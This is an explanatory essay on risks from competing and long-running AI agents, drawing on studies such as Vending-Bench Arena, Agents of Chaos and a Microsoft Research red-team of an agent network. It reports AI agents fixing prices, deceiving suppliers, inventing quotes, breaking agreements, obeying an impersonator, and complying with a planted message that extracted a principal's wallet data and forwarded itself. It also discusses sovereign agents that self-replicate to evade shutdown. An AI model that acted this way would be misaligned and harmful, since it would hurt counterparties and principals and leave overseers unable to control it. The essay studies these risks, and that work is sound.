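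The abstract reports that a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from different training methods. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's win rate was 6.3 points above 50 per cent and misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent. With text feedback, its win rate was 5.9 points above 50 per cent and misrepresentation rose by 14 per cent.

The relative increases also make the change in sales pitches look larger than it was. Llama's rise from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent is about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. Even if each of those had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points the model gained. The rest must have come from something else, such as better writing or exaggeration too mild for the check to flag. In this task, outright misrepresentation looks more like a side effect of training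 than the reason for the model's success, and a developer might be able to remove it without losing many sales.

The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they had no way to catch a false claim. This corresponds to the first row of the selection table, where lying has no expected penalty. A real customer who receives a plastic case can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. The gain in persuasion therefore carried over to humans, but these participants were also choosing between descriptions, without having used the product.

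During training, each message competed only with another draft by the same model. A monopolist that trained a model to please customers could get the same side effect. Competition matters here mainly because it gives companies a stronger reason to train models this way.

### Vending-Bench Arena

Agents face each other directly in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. The Arena builds on a single-agent test, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes. In that test, the agent starts with 500 dollars and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Its score is its final bank balance.

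In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location, where customers nearly always buy the cheapest option. The agents can message and trade with each other. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, agents in the July 2026 games knew that their rivals were AI systems but saw them only under human pseudonyms. They could report each other to a simulated management, which accepted complaints but never acted on them.

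| Results published in 2026 | Price-fixing | Deception and pressure |
|---|---|---|
| February: Claude Opus 4.6 | Organised a cartel that raised bottled water to $3 | Sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it |
| May: Claude Opus 4.8 | Took part, less often than earlier Claude models | Threatened price wars; no lies found |
| June: Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did | Fable 5 planned to control a rival's supplies |
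| July: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | All three took part; Opus 5 did so in all six runs | Opus 5 invented supplier quotes and broke 11 agreements |
| September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None | All three deceived suppliers |

The February results come from Futurism, the July results from Inc. Russia, and the others from Andon Labs' posts. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that earlier Claude models also lied about paying refunds.

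These agreements could fail quickly. In one July game, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost the agents $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, it charged $2.14. If three sellers split the market equally at $2.15, each would earn about 22 cents for every bottle the group sold, while a seller that took every customer at $2.14 would earn 64 cents. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it also charged $2.14. Sol then complained to the management about Opus 5 and demanded that it be fined or disqualified.

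Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. It abandoned one deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which Kimi K3 kept to the deal while Opus 5 and Sol undercut it. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, notes that days earlier Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

The number of games is small, and the models usually had reason to believe the games were simulated. Andon Labs' June post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then considered proposing it as "market stabilization" later in the same run. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many messages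 to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its messages also concerned coordination.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks the results are relevant despite the artificial setting. According to Inc. Russia, he argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models reliably can. If they can't, an agent might treat a real market as another simulation. The games can't show how often that would happen.

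### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents "inadvertently contributed" to the dishonesty of Opus 4.7. It left this training out for Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8 that it had seen in the earlier models, but it still found price-fixing and frequent threats of price wars. Anderson's claim that the bad behaviours disappeared when Anthropic removed the training is accurate for the deception but overstated for the price-fixing and threats.

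Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. Opus 4.8 differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways, and Anthropic doesn't report a comparison in which only this training changed. Anthropic also gives the explanation only for Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview behaved similarly. Some of the deception returned in Fable 5, released twelve days after Opus 4.8. Outsiders don't know what business training Fable 5 received, so they can't tell whether its behaviour supports the explanation or counts against it.

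### Whether dishonesty pays

Without the training, Opus 4.8 did worse in the single-agent test, finishing with 2,992 dollars at the highest reasoning setting, compared with 10,937 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating with other agents. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than 9,000 dollars in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

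But much of the loss had little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, and it kept its Coke priced well above competitors' even after sales stopped. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning also filled the model's limited working memory, which made it summarise its records more often and forget more. At the next-highest setting, Opus 4.8 earned $5,787, compared with $7,971 for Opus 4.7.

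An agent can resist scams without lying, since it can refuse a bad offer without inventing a better one. But Anthropic's training seems to have produced both the resistance to scams and the lying, and removing the training weakened both. A developer under commercial pressure might restore the training for the profits and bring back the dishonesty. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business ability while keeping the model ethical, which would avoid the choice between profit and honesty.

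Results from other models don't show a consistent link between dishonesty and profit. Fable 5 proposed every cartel in its five Arena games and finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which joined none. In the latest games, described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol won three of four without colluding. It averaged $10,530, and each rival about $8,000. But it kept goods it hadn't paid for, while Opus 5.5 made up price histories and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers.

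These models differ in ability as well as honesty, so we can't tell from their balances how much the lies earned. A better test would run copies of the same model in the same market many times, require some of them to be truthful, and compare their profits with those of the other copies. The difference would estimate s in the selection model, at least for that market.

### Adapting to a rival

Agents also change their behaviour during a game, without any new training. In the June games, Opus 4.8 started no cartels but joined those Fable 5 proposed. A test that paired Opus 4.8 only with GPT-5.5 might therefore have found no collusion. In its reasoning, Fable 5 linked a possible price-fixing deal to the "penny wars" that were hurting it and a competitor.

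The prospect of punishment can deter misconduct. In one case, Opus 4.8 declined to collude because it thought this was risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs found that when the model refused to behave unethically, it seemed to be motivated by fear of consequences, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethical reasons. An agent that behaves well only because it expects a penalty may stop behaving well once it learns that complaints go unanswered, as they did in the July games.

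Researchers can also let programs adapt to each other over many generations. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a simulated computer and each tries to be the last one running by making the others crash. In every round, the language model developed a new program to compete against all the earlier ones.

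Over successive rounds, the programs became robust against opponents in general, and programs from separate runs behaved more and more alike. Developers who separately train agents against a growing collection of rivals might likewise arrive at similar strategies, which could add to the correlated behaviour described earlier. The experiment can't show that competition makes agents aggressive, though, because Core War rewards only destroying opponents.

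Training agents on real tasks may create competition that developers don't intend. Anderson describes a case where several agents work on one task and training rewards each according to how much it seems to have contributed. An agent could then gain by letting others do the work, by claiming credit for it, or by hiding its own progress so that nobody else can claim it. Anderson argues that adding a model to watch for such tricks may not help for long, because training would still reward the tricks that the monitor misses. He presents this as a hazard of future training, not something researchers have already observed. The selection model has the same concealment problem, with market rounds in place of training rounds.

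### The evolutionary argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, extends this reasoning to AI development as a whole in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI agents meet these conditions because developers build many versions, reuse code and data from successful ones, and drop those nobody wants.

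Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour agents that take over human work, deceive others and gain power. A company that keeps a person in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't, so competition would also reduce human control. He doubts that the forces that made cooperation worthwhile in nature, such as kinship and repeated exchange, would protect people. AI systems aren't our relatives, and they may eventually gain more from cooperating with each other than with us.

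In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch describes processes that would continue whichever agents took part. In one of his stories, companies automate their management because those that do grow faster. They increasingly trade with each other, and over time their products serve the network of companies more than they serve people. If one company refuses to automate, another takes its place. On this view, making any single agent safe is not enough, because one that behaves like the others would replace it.

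Both arguments show that selection can act on AI agents, but the traits it favours depend on what makes an agent spread. After thousands of years of breeding by farmers, cattle are tamer than their wild ancestors. If buyers avoid agents that lie, the same arithmetic in the selection model gives careful agents the advantage. Critch's point about replacements would then mean that honest agents replace dishonest ones.

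### Who does the selecting

Developers, customers and courts influence which agents survive, and some evidence suggests that they favor trustworthy ones. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 without the training that had helped its predecessor earn more. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and El and Zou based their check for misrepresentation on such rules. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to make it, and none of the three models in the September games colluded.

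However, the people who choose an agent are often not the people it harms. Alder won't keep an agent that lies to Alder, but it may keep one that lies to the wholesaler to get discounts. In September, all three models deceived suppliers, who had no say in which model a vending business used. Customers' choices can make agents loyal to their principals but leave them dishonest towards everyone else. The law can protect the wholesaler, but only if someone detects the lie and can prove it.

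Andon Labs speculates that the limits Fable 5 observed depended more on how easily others could detect an act than on how much harm it would do. Insurance fraud, for example, leaves records, while a bluff about a rival quote usually doesn't. If that reading is right, penalties for the most visible misconduct have already had an effect, but misconduct that is harder to see remains profitable.

A few companies can also change more at once than the evolutionary picture suggests. Many agents run on a small number of models, so a developer can alter a large part of the population with one release, without waiting 45 rounds. Dishonesty can return just as quickly with the next release. Buyers and suppliers could put steadier pressure on developers if they knew which model they were dealing with, but an agent that trades under a pseudonym, as in the Arena, doesn't carry a reputation from one deal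 to the next.

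## What continuous operation adds

A group of agents can also become more dangerous by running longer, even if nobody retrains or replaces them. Rare errors have more chances to occur, although they would add up even if every agent started afresh every four hours. Agents that keep running can also repeat a harmful exchange many times, or act for weeks on a mistake in their memory. Short tests may miss these last two problems, however often a developer runs them, because both depend on an agent running continuously.

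### Rare errors and long exposure

Suppose an agent makes one serious error per 10,000 hours of operation, such as ordering ten times as many gear sets as it needs. A company that runs 100 of these agents around the clock for 30 days accumulates 100 × 30 × 24, or 72,000, agent-hours and can expect about seven serious errors. If r is the error rate per hour and h is the number of agent-hours, the probability of at least one error is

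1 − e^(−rh).

This comes to 99.9 per cent for the month of operation and 0.04 per cent for a four-hour test of one agent.

Even a long series of error-free tests is weak evidence of a low error rate. If a developer runs 100 four-hour tests and sees no error, the true rate could be as high as 3 errors per 400 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the company's agents would make about 540 errors in the month. If the true rate were one error per 10,000 hours, the developer would need about 7,500 four-hour tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one.

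The formula assumes that errors are independent, so the chance of an error in any hour doesn't depend on what happened earlier or on what the other agents do. This may not hold for agents that share a model, like the identical buying agents in the earlier shortage example. If all 100 agents always erred in the same hour, the chance of any error in a given month would be only about 7 per cent. The company would usually see a month without errors and could easily mistake it for proof of safety.

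The error rate may also change as an agent accumulates memory and unfinished tasks. If it started at one in 10,000 and rose steadily to four times that by day 30, the agents would make about 18 errors in the month instead of seven. A test that starts from a clean copy would measure only the initial rate. An experimenter could isolate the effect of continuity by comparing 100 runs of 30 days with 18,000 runs of four hours. Both add up to 72,000 agent-hours, so total running time couldn't explain a difference in their error rates.

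The time it takes to correct an error also matters. At the constant rate, the company's agents make a serious error about every four days. If people take ten days on average to find and repair each one, there will be two or three uncorrected errors at any time.

### Loops without a stopping rule

Two programs that each follow a sensible rule can together produce an absurd result. In 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. Eisen's account of what followed is in the AI Incident Database as *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

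Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook, presumably to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed the margin to buy a copy if somebody ordered one.

Let P be bordeebook's price at the start of a cycle. Profnath then charges 0.9983P, and bordeebook responds with 1.270589 × 0.9983P, or about 1.268P. The price therefore grows by 26.8 per cent per cycle and doubles in just under three days. After n cycles it is

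P × 1.268ⁿ.

Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57 on the second day he watched. Eight cycles at the exact multipliers would raise that price to within $50 of the peak in his title. The day after the peak, profnath cut its price to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, probably because somebody had finally noticed. Rising from $134.97 to the peak would take about 51 daily cycles, or seven weeks.

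Neither program would have looked faulty in a test against a fixed price. If the rival's price had stayed at $134.97, profnath's program would have charged $134.74 and stayed there. The prices kept rising only because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise. The loop probably did little harm, since buyers could ignore both offers and buy a used copy.

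A much faster loop occurred in American financial markets on 6 May 2010, during the Flash Crash. The official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), begins with a large investor's program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. According to the passages that Mother Jones (2010) quotes, the program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, found too few other buyers and began to trade the contracts rapidly among themselves.

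This trading raised the volume, and under the 9 per cent rule the program sells faster when volume is higher. For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next. If traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000 a minute, it tries to sell 4,500, even though no new buyer has arrived.

The E-Mini fell about 3 per cent between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and its price soon began to recover. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several market participants disputed the official explanation, denying that the fund's sale caused the crash. The case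 is therefore better evidence that such a loop can form than that the loop explains the whole event.

A loop's danger depends on how many times it can repeat before something interrupts it, which may have little to do with how long the programs have been running. The book's price took weeks to become absurd, so someone who checked prices once a day could have stopped the booksellers after a rise of 27 per cent. The same person would have missed the Flash Crash, which took minutes.

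### Six agents for two weeks

The booksellers' programs could not recognise that no book on flies is worth 23 million dollars, but a language model might. However, *Agents of Chaos* includes cases in which an agent recognised a problem and did not stop it. The six agents in that laboratory study ran around the clock, each on its own virtual machine with email, chat and the ability to execute commands. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Every 30 minutes, the software prompted each agent to go through a checklist, and the agents could also schedule tasks for later.

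Even routine instructions needed a stopping rule. When the team told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept replying to messages it had already answered. The team eventually fixed this by restricting the agent to unread email.

One of the researchers then tried to draw agents into loops. She asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. She then asked it to monitor a file and record the time of each check in that same file, so that every check would change it. Ash started two background programs with no end condition and said the setup was complete. When she asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create programs that were hard to stop, but it left the first two running and offered to build a larger version.

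In another attempt, an agent called Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself. It posted its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash identified the mistake but didn't intervene, and Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

The longest loop began when the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. One version of the paper says the loop lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The web version, which links to the chat logs, says it lasted about an hour, after which the agents ended their scheduled relays themselves. The shorter figure is better documented, so the nine-day figure is poor evidence that agents can't end a conversation. Sixty thousand tokens is also only about 45,000 words, a small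 amount for two agents. Flux had also set up a scheduled task to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely, which was a more lasting problem.

People can also misjudge whether agents are in a loop. The team thought of these tests after an owner saw two agents replying to each other, seemingly endlessly, and shut Flux down in a panic. It turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages.

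Small requests can also accumulate into a failure. A researcher asked two agents she didn't own to remember all their conversations with her, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. After the tenth, the email server stopped working properly. Testing each email separately would not have revealed the problem.

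The agents also refused many bad requests. When a researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash detected the deception by checking the permanent user number in the same channel. An agent called Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number, though it later disclosed the number in the full text of an email. Ash gave in to a series of unreasonable demands from a researcher who accused it of violating his privacy, but refused to delete its whole memory file. In another case, agents recognised an attempt to manipulate them.

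The study is weaker evidence about continuous operation than its setup suggests. The agents were always available, but humans initiated most of their actions, and the agents spent little of the two weeks pursuing goals by themselves. They rarely used their scheduling tools unless an owner directed them to, and they usually asked for instructions even when told to act on their own. Some scheduled tasks also failed until a software update on 10 February. More persistent agents could cause more loops, or they could be better at noticing and ending them.

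### How memory carries errors forward

An agent without memory repeats a mistake only if the same situation misleads it again, but an agent with memory can store the mistake and use it in decisions about other situations. If Alder's agent wrongly records on Monday that the wholesaler accepts returns, it may overorder every night until someone corrects the note.

Suppose an agent writes a summary of its work each day, and each summary has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious error that then stays in memory. If the agent starts afresh every day, the chance that it is working from such an error is never more than 1 per cent. If it keeps every summary, the chance rises to about 26 per cent after 30 days. If a daily review also corrects a fifth of the stored errors, the chance levels off at about 5 per cent. Risk therefore doesn't have to keep growing with long memory, as long as someone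 or something removes errors about as fast as new ones arrive.

The software used in *Agents of Chaos* included several files in the model's input at every turn. These files contained the agent's personality, its instructions and facts about its user, and the agent could edit all of them. This lets an agent learn from conversation, but it also lets the agent rewrite the instructions it will follow later, so a stranger who persuades it to do so has a lasting influence on its behavior.

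Useful memories can also fail to carry over between channels. After Ash detected the researcher posing as its owner, the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name. There, Ash still had its general knowledge of who its owner was but not the recent evidence of impersonation, and it accepted him. He then got Ash to delete its memory files, change its name and give him administrative access.

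Correcting an agent's memory can be hard because copies may exist in several places. After one researcher complained, Ash removed researchers' names from its files and told him that the record was gone. Ash still recognised him, because the conversation remained in its current session. Someone else may also hold a copy. Another agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for credential theft, based on Ash's own post about a deleted password. Alder's agent could likewise correct its notes on Birch and still meet other agents that had stored the original accusation.

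In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Zidi Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task resembled one in memory, an agent's output tended to resemble the stored output. Errors in the stored examples could therefore compound and worsen later performance. The same tendency helps when the stored example is good, so choosing what to save and what to delete matters more than keeping memory short.

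### Drift over long runs

An agent can also gradually drift from its original goal without anyone changing its instructions. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then pressured them to pursue competing ones. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. As their context grew longer, the models became more likely to continue the patterns in it, and drift increased with this tendency. An agent that has cut corners for a week may therefore keep doing so partly because its own record is full of examples.

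The models in that experiment are old, and 100,000 tokens is short for an agent that runs for weeks. Andon Labs tested much longer runs in 2025 with the original version of its vending machine simulation. Every model had some runs that fell apart after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or became absorbed in a side issue, and the models rarely recovered. These failures didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so forgetting is unlikely to explain all of them. Andon Labs later suspected crowded memory in the case of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may matter more for some models than others.

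An average over many runs can hide this kind of failure. If nine runs make steady profits and a tenth collapses in its fourth month, all ten will look successful in a one-month test. The principal of the tenth agent would benefit more from an alarm that detects the collapse than from a higher average profit.

An agent can also fail in the opposite way to drift, by holding on to an outdated instruction. The trading agents described earlier did this despite heavy losses. A developer who reduces drift by making an agent stick more firmly to its first instructions might make this rigidity worse. Whether an agent should accept a change to its goal depends on who is trying to change it. Alder's agent should stop buying gear sets when Alder cancels the bicycle model, but not because a long conversation with Birch's agent has made cancelling seem natural.

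The AI Village is the longest public example of agents that share an environment. Its environment and shared memory remained usable for more than a year despite the agents' errors, and the group learned from failed contacts with outside agents.

The Village's agents have not run without interruption throughout the project. When it began in 2025, they worked for a few hours a day. Its organisers also add newer models, which makes it hard to tell whether an improvement came from experience or from a better model. Observers can see kinds of behaviour that emerge over months, but they can't measure how much continuity contributes to them because the Village has no matching group of agents without memory.

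### Agents that pay for themselves

Most agents stop when their principal stops paying for them. An agent that earned money could, in principle, rent its own computers and keep running. The paper *Self-Sovereign Agent* uses its title term for systems that keep themselves running by acquiring the resources they need. According to Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, Dawn Song and her co-authors list four abilities such an agent requires: deciding what to do, paying for its computing, moving its model and software between providers, and adapting to changes in its environment.

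In November 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report by Ben Hayum on what he calls sovereign agents. News articles such as Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) brought it to a wider public. Digi24's Romanian account of the report, *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, explains that these agents would seek to survive independently of human oversight. Hayum contrasts them with "persistent agents", a term he uses more narrowly than usual, for agents that escaped their restrictions during security tests in the summer of 2026.

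Hayum describes three ways an agent could become sovereign. Someone could tell it to survive, or give it a task so long or difficult that it never ends. The agent could also conclude that staying in operation is the best way to complete its task, which is a form of goal defence. A task without an end is the easiest of these to create by accident. Flux's scheduled task for checking messages had no end, though its owner could switch off the server it ran on.

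The evidence for the separate steps varies a good deal.

| Step | Evidence so far | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Run continuously with tools and memory | Six agents did so for two weeks in *Agents of Chaos* | The agents relied heavily on human direction |
| Break into other machines and copy itself | Models did so in tests by Palisade Research | The experimenters told them to replicate and chose weak targets |
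| Set up a model on new hardware | Anthropic's agents did so in experiments | Whether they could do it unnoticed on machines that others defend |
| Earn enough to pay for computing | The developers of a platform called Conway claimed this in February 2026 | Independent confirmation |
| Survive for long against efforts to remove it | Scenarios only | Whether any agent can do it |

In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the Palisade tests found very large gains between models in the ability to hack from one machine to the next and start new copies. He also stresses that the models were told to be fully autonomous and that the targets were intentionally exploitable. The tests therefore measure whether a model can replicate when someone wants it to, and provide little evidence about whether it would choose to. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing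 program that would deploy AI agents* mentions that agents in Anthropic's experiments set up models on different hardware and replicated across a network.

An agent that succeeds at each step separately may still fail to complete all of them in sequence. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of success at each of five steps, it would complete all five about a third of the time. It would then have to keep earning money and avoiding detection. But an agent that can retry after a failure may need only one success, and developers can run many agents at once.

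An agent can easily copy its instructions, memory and tools, because they are ordinary files. The model itself is much larger, and a closed model such as Claude stays on computers that the developer or its partners control. An agent that copies only its own files therefore still depends on the model's provider, which can cut off every copy at once. *Agents of Chaos* describes a small example of this dependence. When an agent called Quinn began to write about Hong Kong politics, the provider of its model, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly cut off its replies with an unexplained error. An agent could avoid this dependence by running a model with openly published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it would then need powerful hardware of its own.

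The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't copy their weights or try to obtain other computers to run on, according to Hyperdimensional. Somebody could therefore have stopped them by disconnecting the machines they ran on.

### Whether anyone could stop them

According to Digi24, the report warns that if sovereign agents built resilient, decentralised and untraceable infrastructure, there would be no way left to stop them. Much depends on whether they could build it. Even without a single off switch, people could shrink a population of agents by removing copies faster than the agents make new ones.

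Suppose each copy of an agent earns 30 dollars a day, pays 20 for computing, and needs 100 dollars to set up another copy. It can create one every ten days, so the population grows by about 10 per cent a day before any losses. If computer owners and hosting companies remove 5 per cent of copies a day, the population still doubles in about two weeks, but if they remove 15 per cent, it halves in about the same time. Secrecy lowers the removal rate, while higher computing costs or less paid work slow growth. An agent that can't cover its costs doesn't replicate unless it steals money or computing power.

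The example also suggests why agents that never replicate may be easier to overlook. An agent that earns just enough to cover its costs attracts little attention and can wait for better opportunities. But a closed account or an expensive month could shut it down.

The numbers are invented, and nobody has published reliable figures for what an unsupervised agent can earn. Some indirect evidence counts against early claims of independence. In February 2026, the month Conway appeared, the agents in *Agents of Chaos* needed substantial human help to open an email account. Hayum acknowledges that agents had limited abilities then but argues that they have advanced considerably since. But greater ability doesn't by itself show that an agent would use it to survive.

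Some developers may want agents to spread. The US Army is reportedly developing agents that would replicate across an enemy's network like a computer worm and destroy themselves once their mission is over. According to Tom's Hardware, the programme is still in early prototyping. Self-destruction works as a stopping rule only if an agent correctly recognises that its mission has ended. An agent that waits for a target it can never find would have the kind of endless task Hayum describes.

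A more ordinary problem can arise without an agent earning money or copying itself. An employee at Alder might start an agent, connect it to a company account and leave for another job. The agent would keep bidding for gear sets as long as the account had money to cover its bills, using credentials and following instructions that nobody at Alder remembered. It would be easy to switch off, but someone would first have to notice that it was still running.

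## How behaviour spreads between agents on a network

An agent that runs for weeks keeps reading what other agents write and can pick up their behaviour. Birch's agent might post on a trade forum that ordering under several names gets around the wholesaler's limits. Alder's agent reads the tip, tries it and recommends it to others. The trick can then spread to agents that never behaved this way in their developers' tests.

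Anderson describes two ways behaviour can spread between agents. Agents can adopt ideas or behaviour from each other, as with the tip on the forum. Many agents can also react in the same way to the same feature of a shared environment, without any contact between them. For instance, a misleading sentence on the wholesaler's stock page could make every buyer's agent that reads it order too much on the same night.

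### When a message keeps spreading

Suppose each agent that adopts a message passes it on to n readers, and a share a of those readers adopt it in turn. Each adopter then produces, on average,

R = n × a

new adopters. If R is below 1, each round of passing on adds fewer adopters than the one before, and the expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

If R is above 1, the message can keep spreading until there are no new readers left. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for infectious diseases.

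| Readers per adopter | Share who adopt | New adopters per adopter (R) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 0.8 | 5 agents |
| 20 | 6% | 1.2 | Can keep growing |
| 10 | 6% | 0.6 | 2.5 agents |
| 40 | 4% | 1.6 | Can keep growing |

If each agent that adopts a message passes it to 20 readers and 4 per cent of them adopt it, about five agents adopt it before it dies out. At 6 per cent, the average total passes 200 agents after 20 rounds, which takes less than two hours if agents check their messages every five minutes. But about two times in three, a message with the higher adoption rate still dies out because, by chance, too few of its early readers adopt it. Several harmful messages could therefore die out before another that is no more persuasive spreads out of control.

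A developer who tests one agent can measure only a. In 100 trials, the expected number of adoptions is four at the lower rate and six at the higher one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Even a perfect measurement of a would leave n unknown, because n depends on where companies deploy the agent and how many other agents read what it writes.

The formula also assumes that readers respond independently. If they share a model, like the identical buying agents described earlier, an average adoption rate of 4 per cent could mean that one message in 25 persuades all of them and the rest persuade none.

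Spread through a shared environment has no threshold, because no agent needs to pass anything on. If 1,000 agents read the wholesaler's misleading sentence and 4 per cent act on it, 40 agents misbehave at once, and more will follow until somebody corrects the page. The correction ends the problem for new readers, but a message that agents repeat to each other can keep spreading after the original is deleted.

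### How agents judge their sources

The adoption rate depends partly on whether agents can tell a reliable source from an unreliable one. Anthropic tested this by giving a listener agent ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information came from four scouts, whose scripted reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. It could still identify the liar in principle, because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

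Newer models did better. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent. The scouts followed a script, so this was a single-agent test. Single-agent tests can therefore measure at least part of what makes an agent easy to mislead.

An agent can also be too slow to believe a source. For example, four of Alder's agents might have to choose a supplier. All of them know that one supplier is cheap, but only one knows that its last shipment was defective. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The group can find the better option only if the agent with the decisive fact shares it and the others believe it. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on such choices in hiring, investment and property, with 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents picked the better option about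 85 per cent of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed at sharing information rather than at reasoning about it.

Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical would help in the lying scout experiment but hurt in the hidden profile experiment, where the lone dissenter is right. People manage this conflict partly through institutions such as courts, which discount testimony from someone with an interest in the case but still protect a lone witness. But Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so better judgement can ease the conflict without new institutions. Neither experiment included a liar that changed its story in response to suspicion, as real adversaries would.

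### One message in a network of agents

In *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), Microsoft Research tested what happens when someone deliberately starts the spread of a behaviour between agents. The test used a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, and the agents had weeks of conversation history from a forum, private messages and a marketplace.

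In one test, the researchers sent one agent a message, presented as a game, with instructions to send back private data about its principal's wallet and then forward the message to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied. The message returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. This used more than 100 calls to language models, which the agents' principals paid for.

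Each agent forwarded the message to one other, so n was 1 and the message could travel far only if almost every agent complied. If each had complied nine times out of ten, it would have reached ten agents on average. All six agents in the test complied, but a sample that small is consistent with a true compliance rate of only about 60 per cent. The test therefore shows that such a chain is possible, but not how far one would travel among more agents or newer models.

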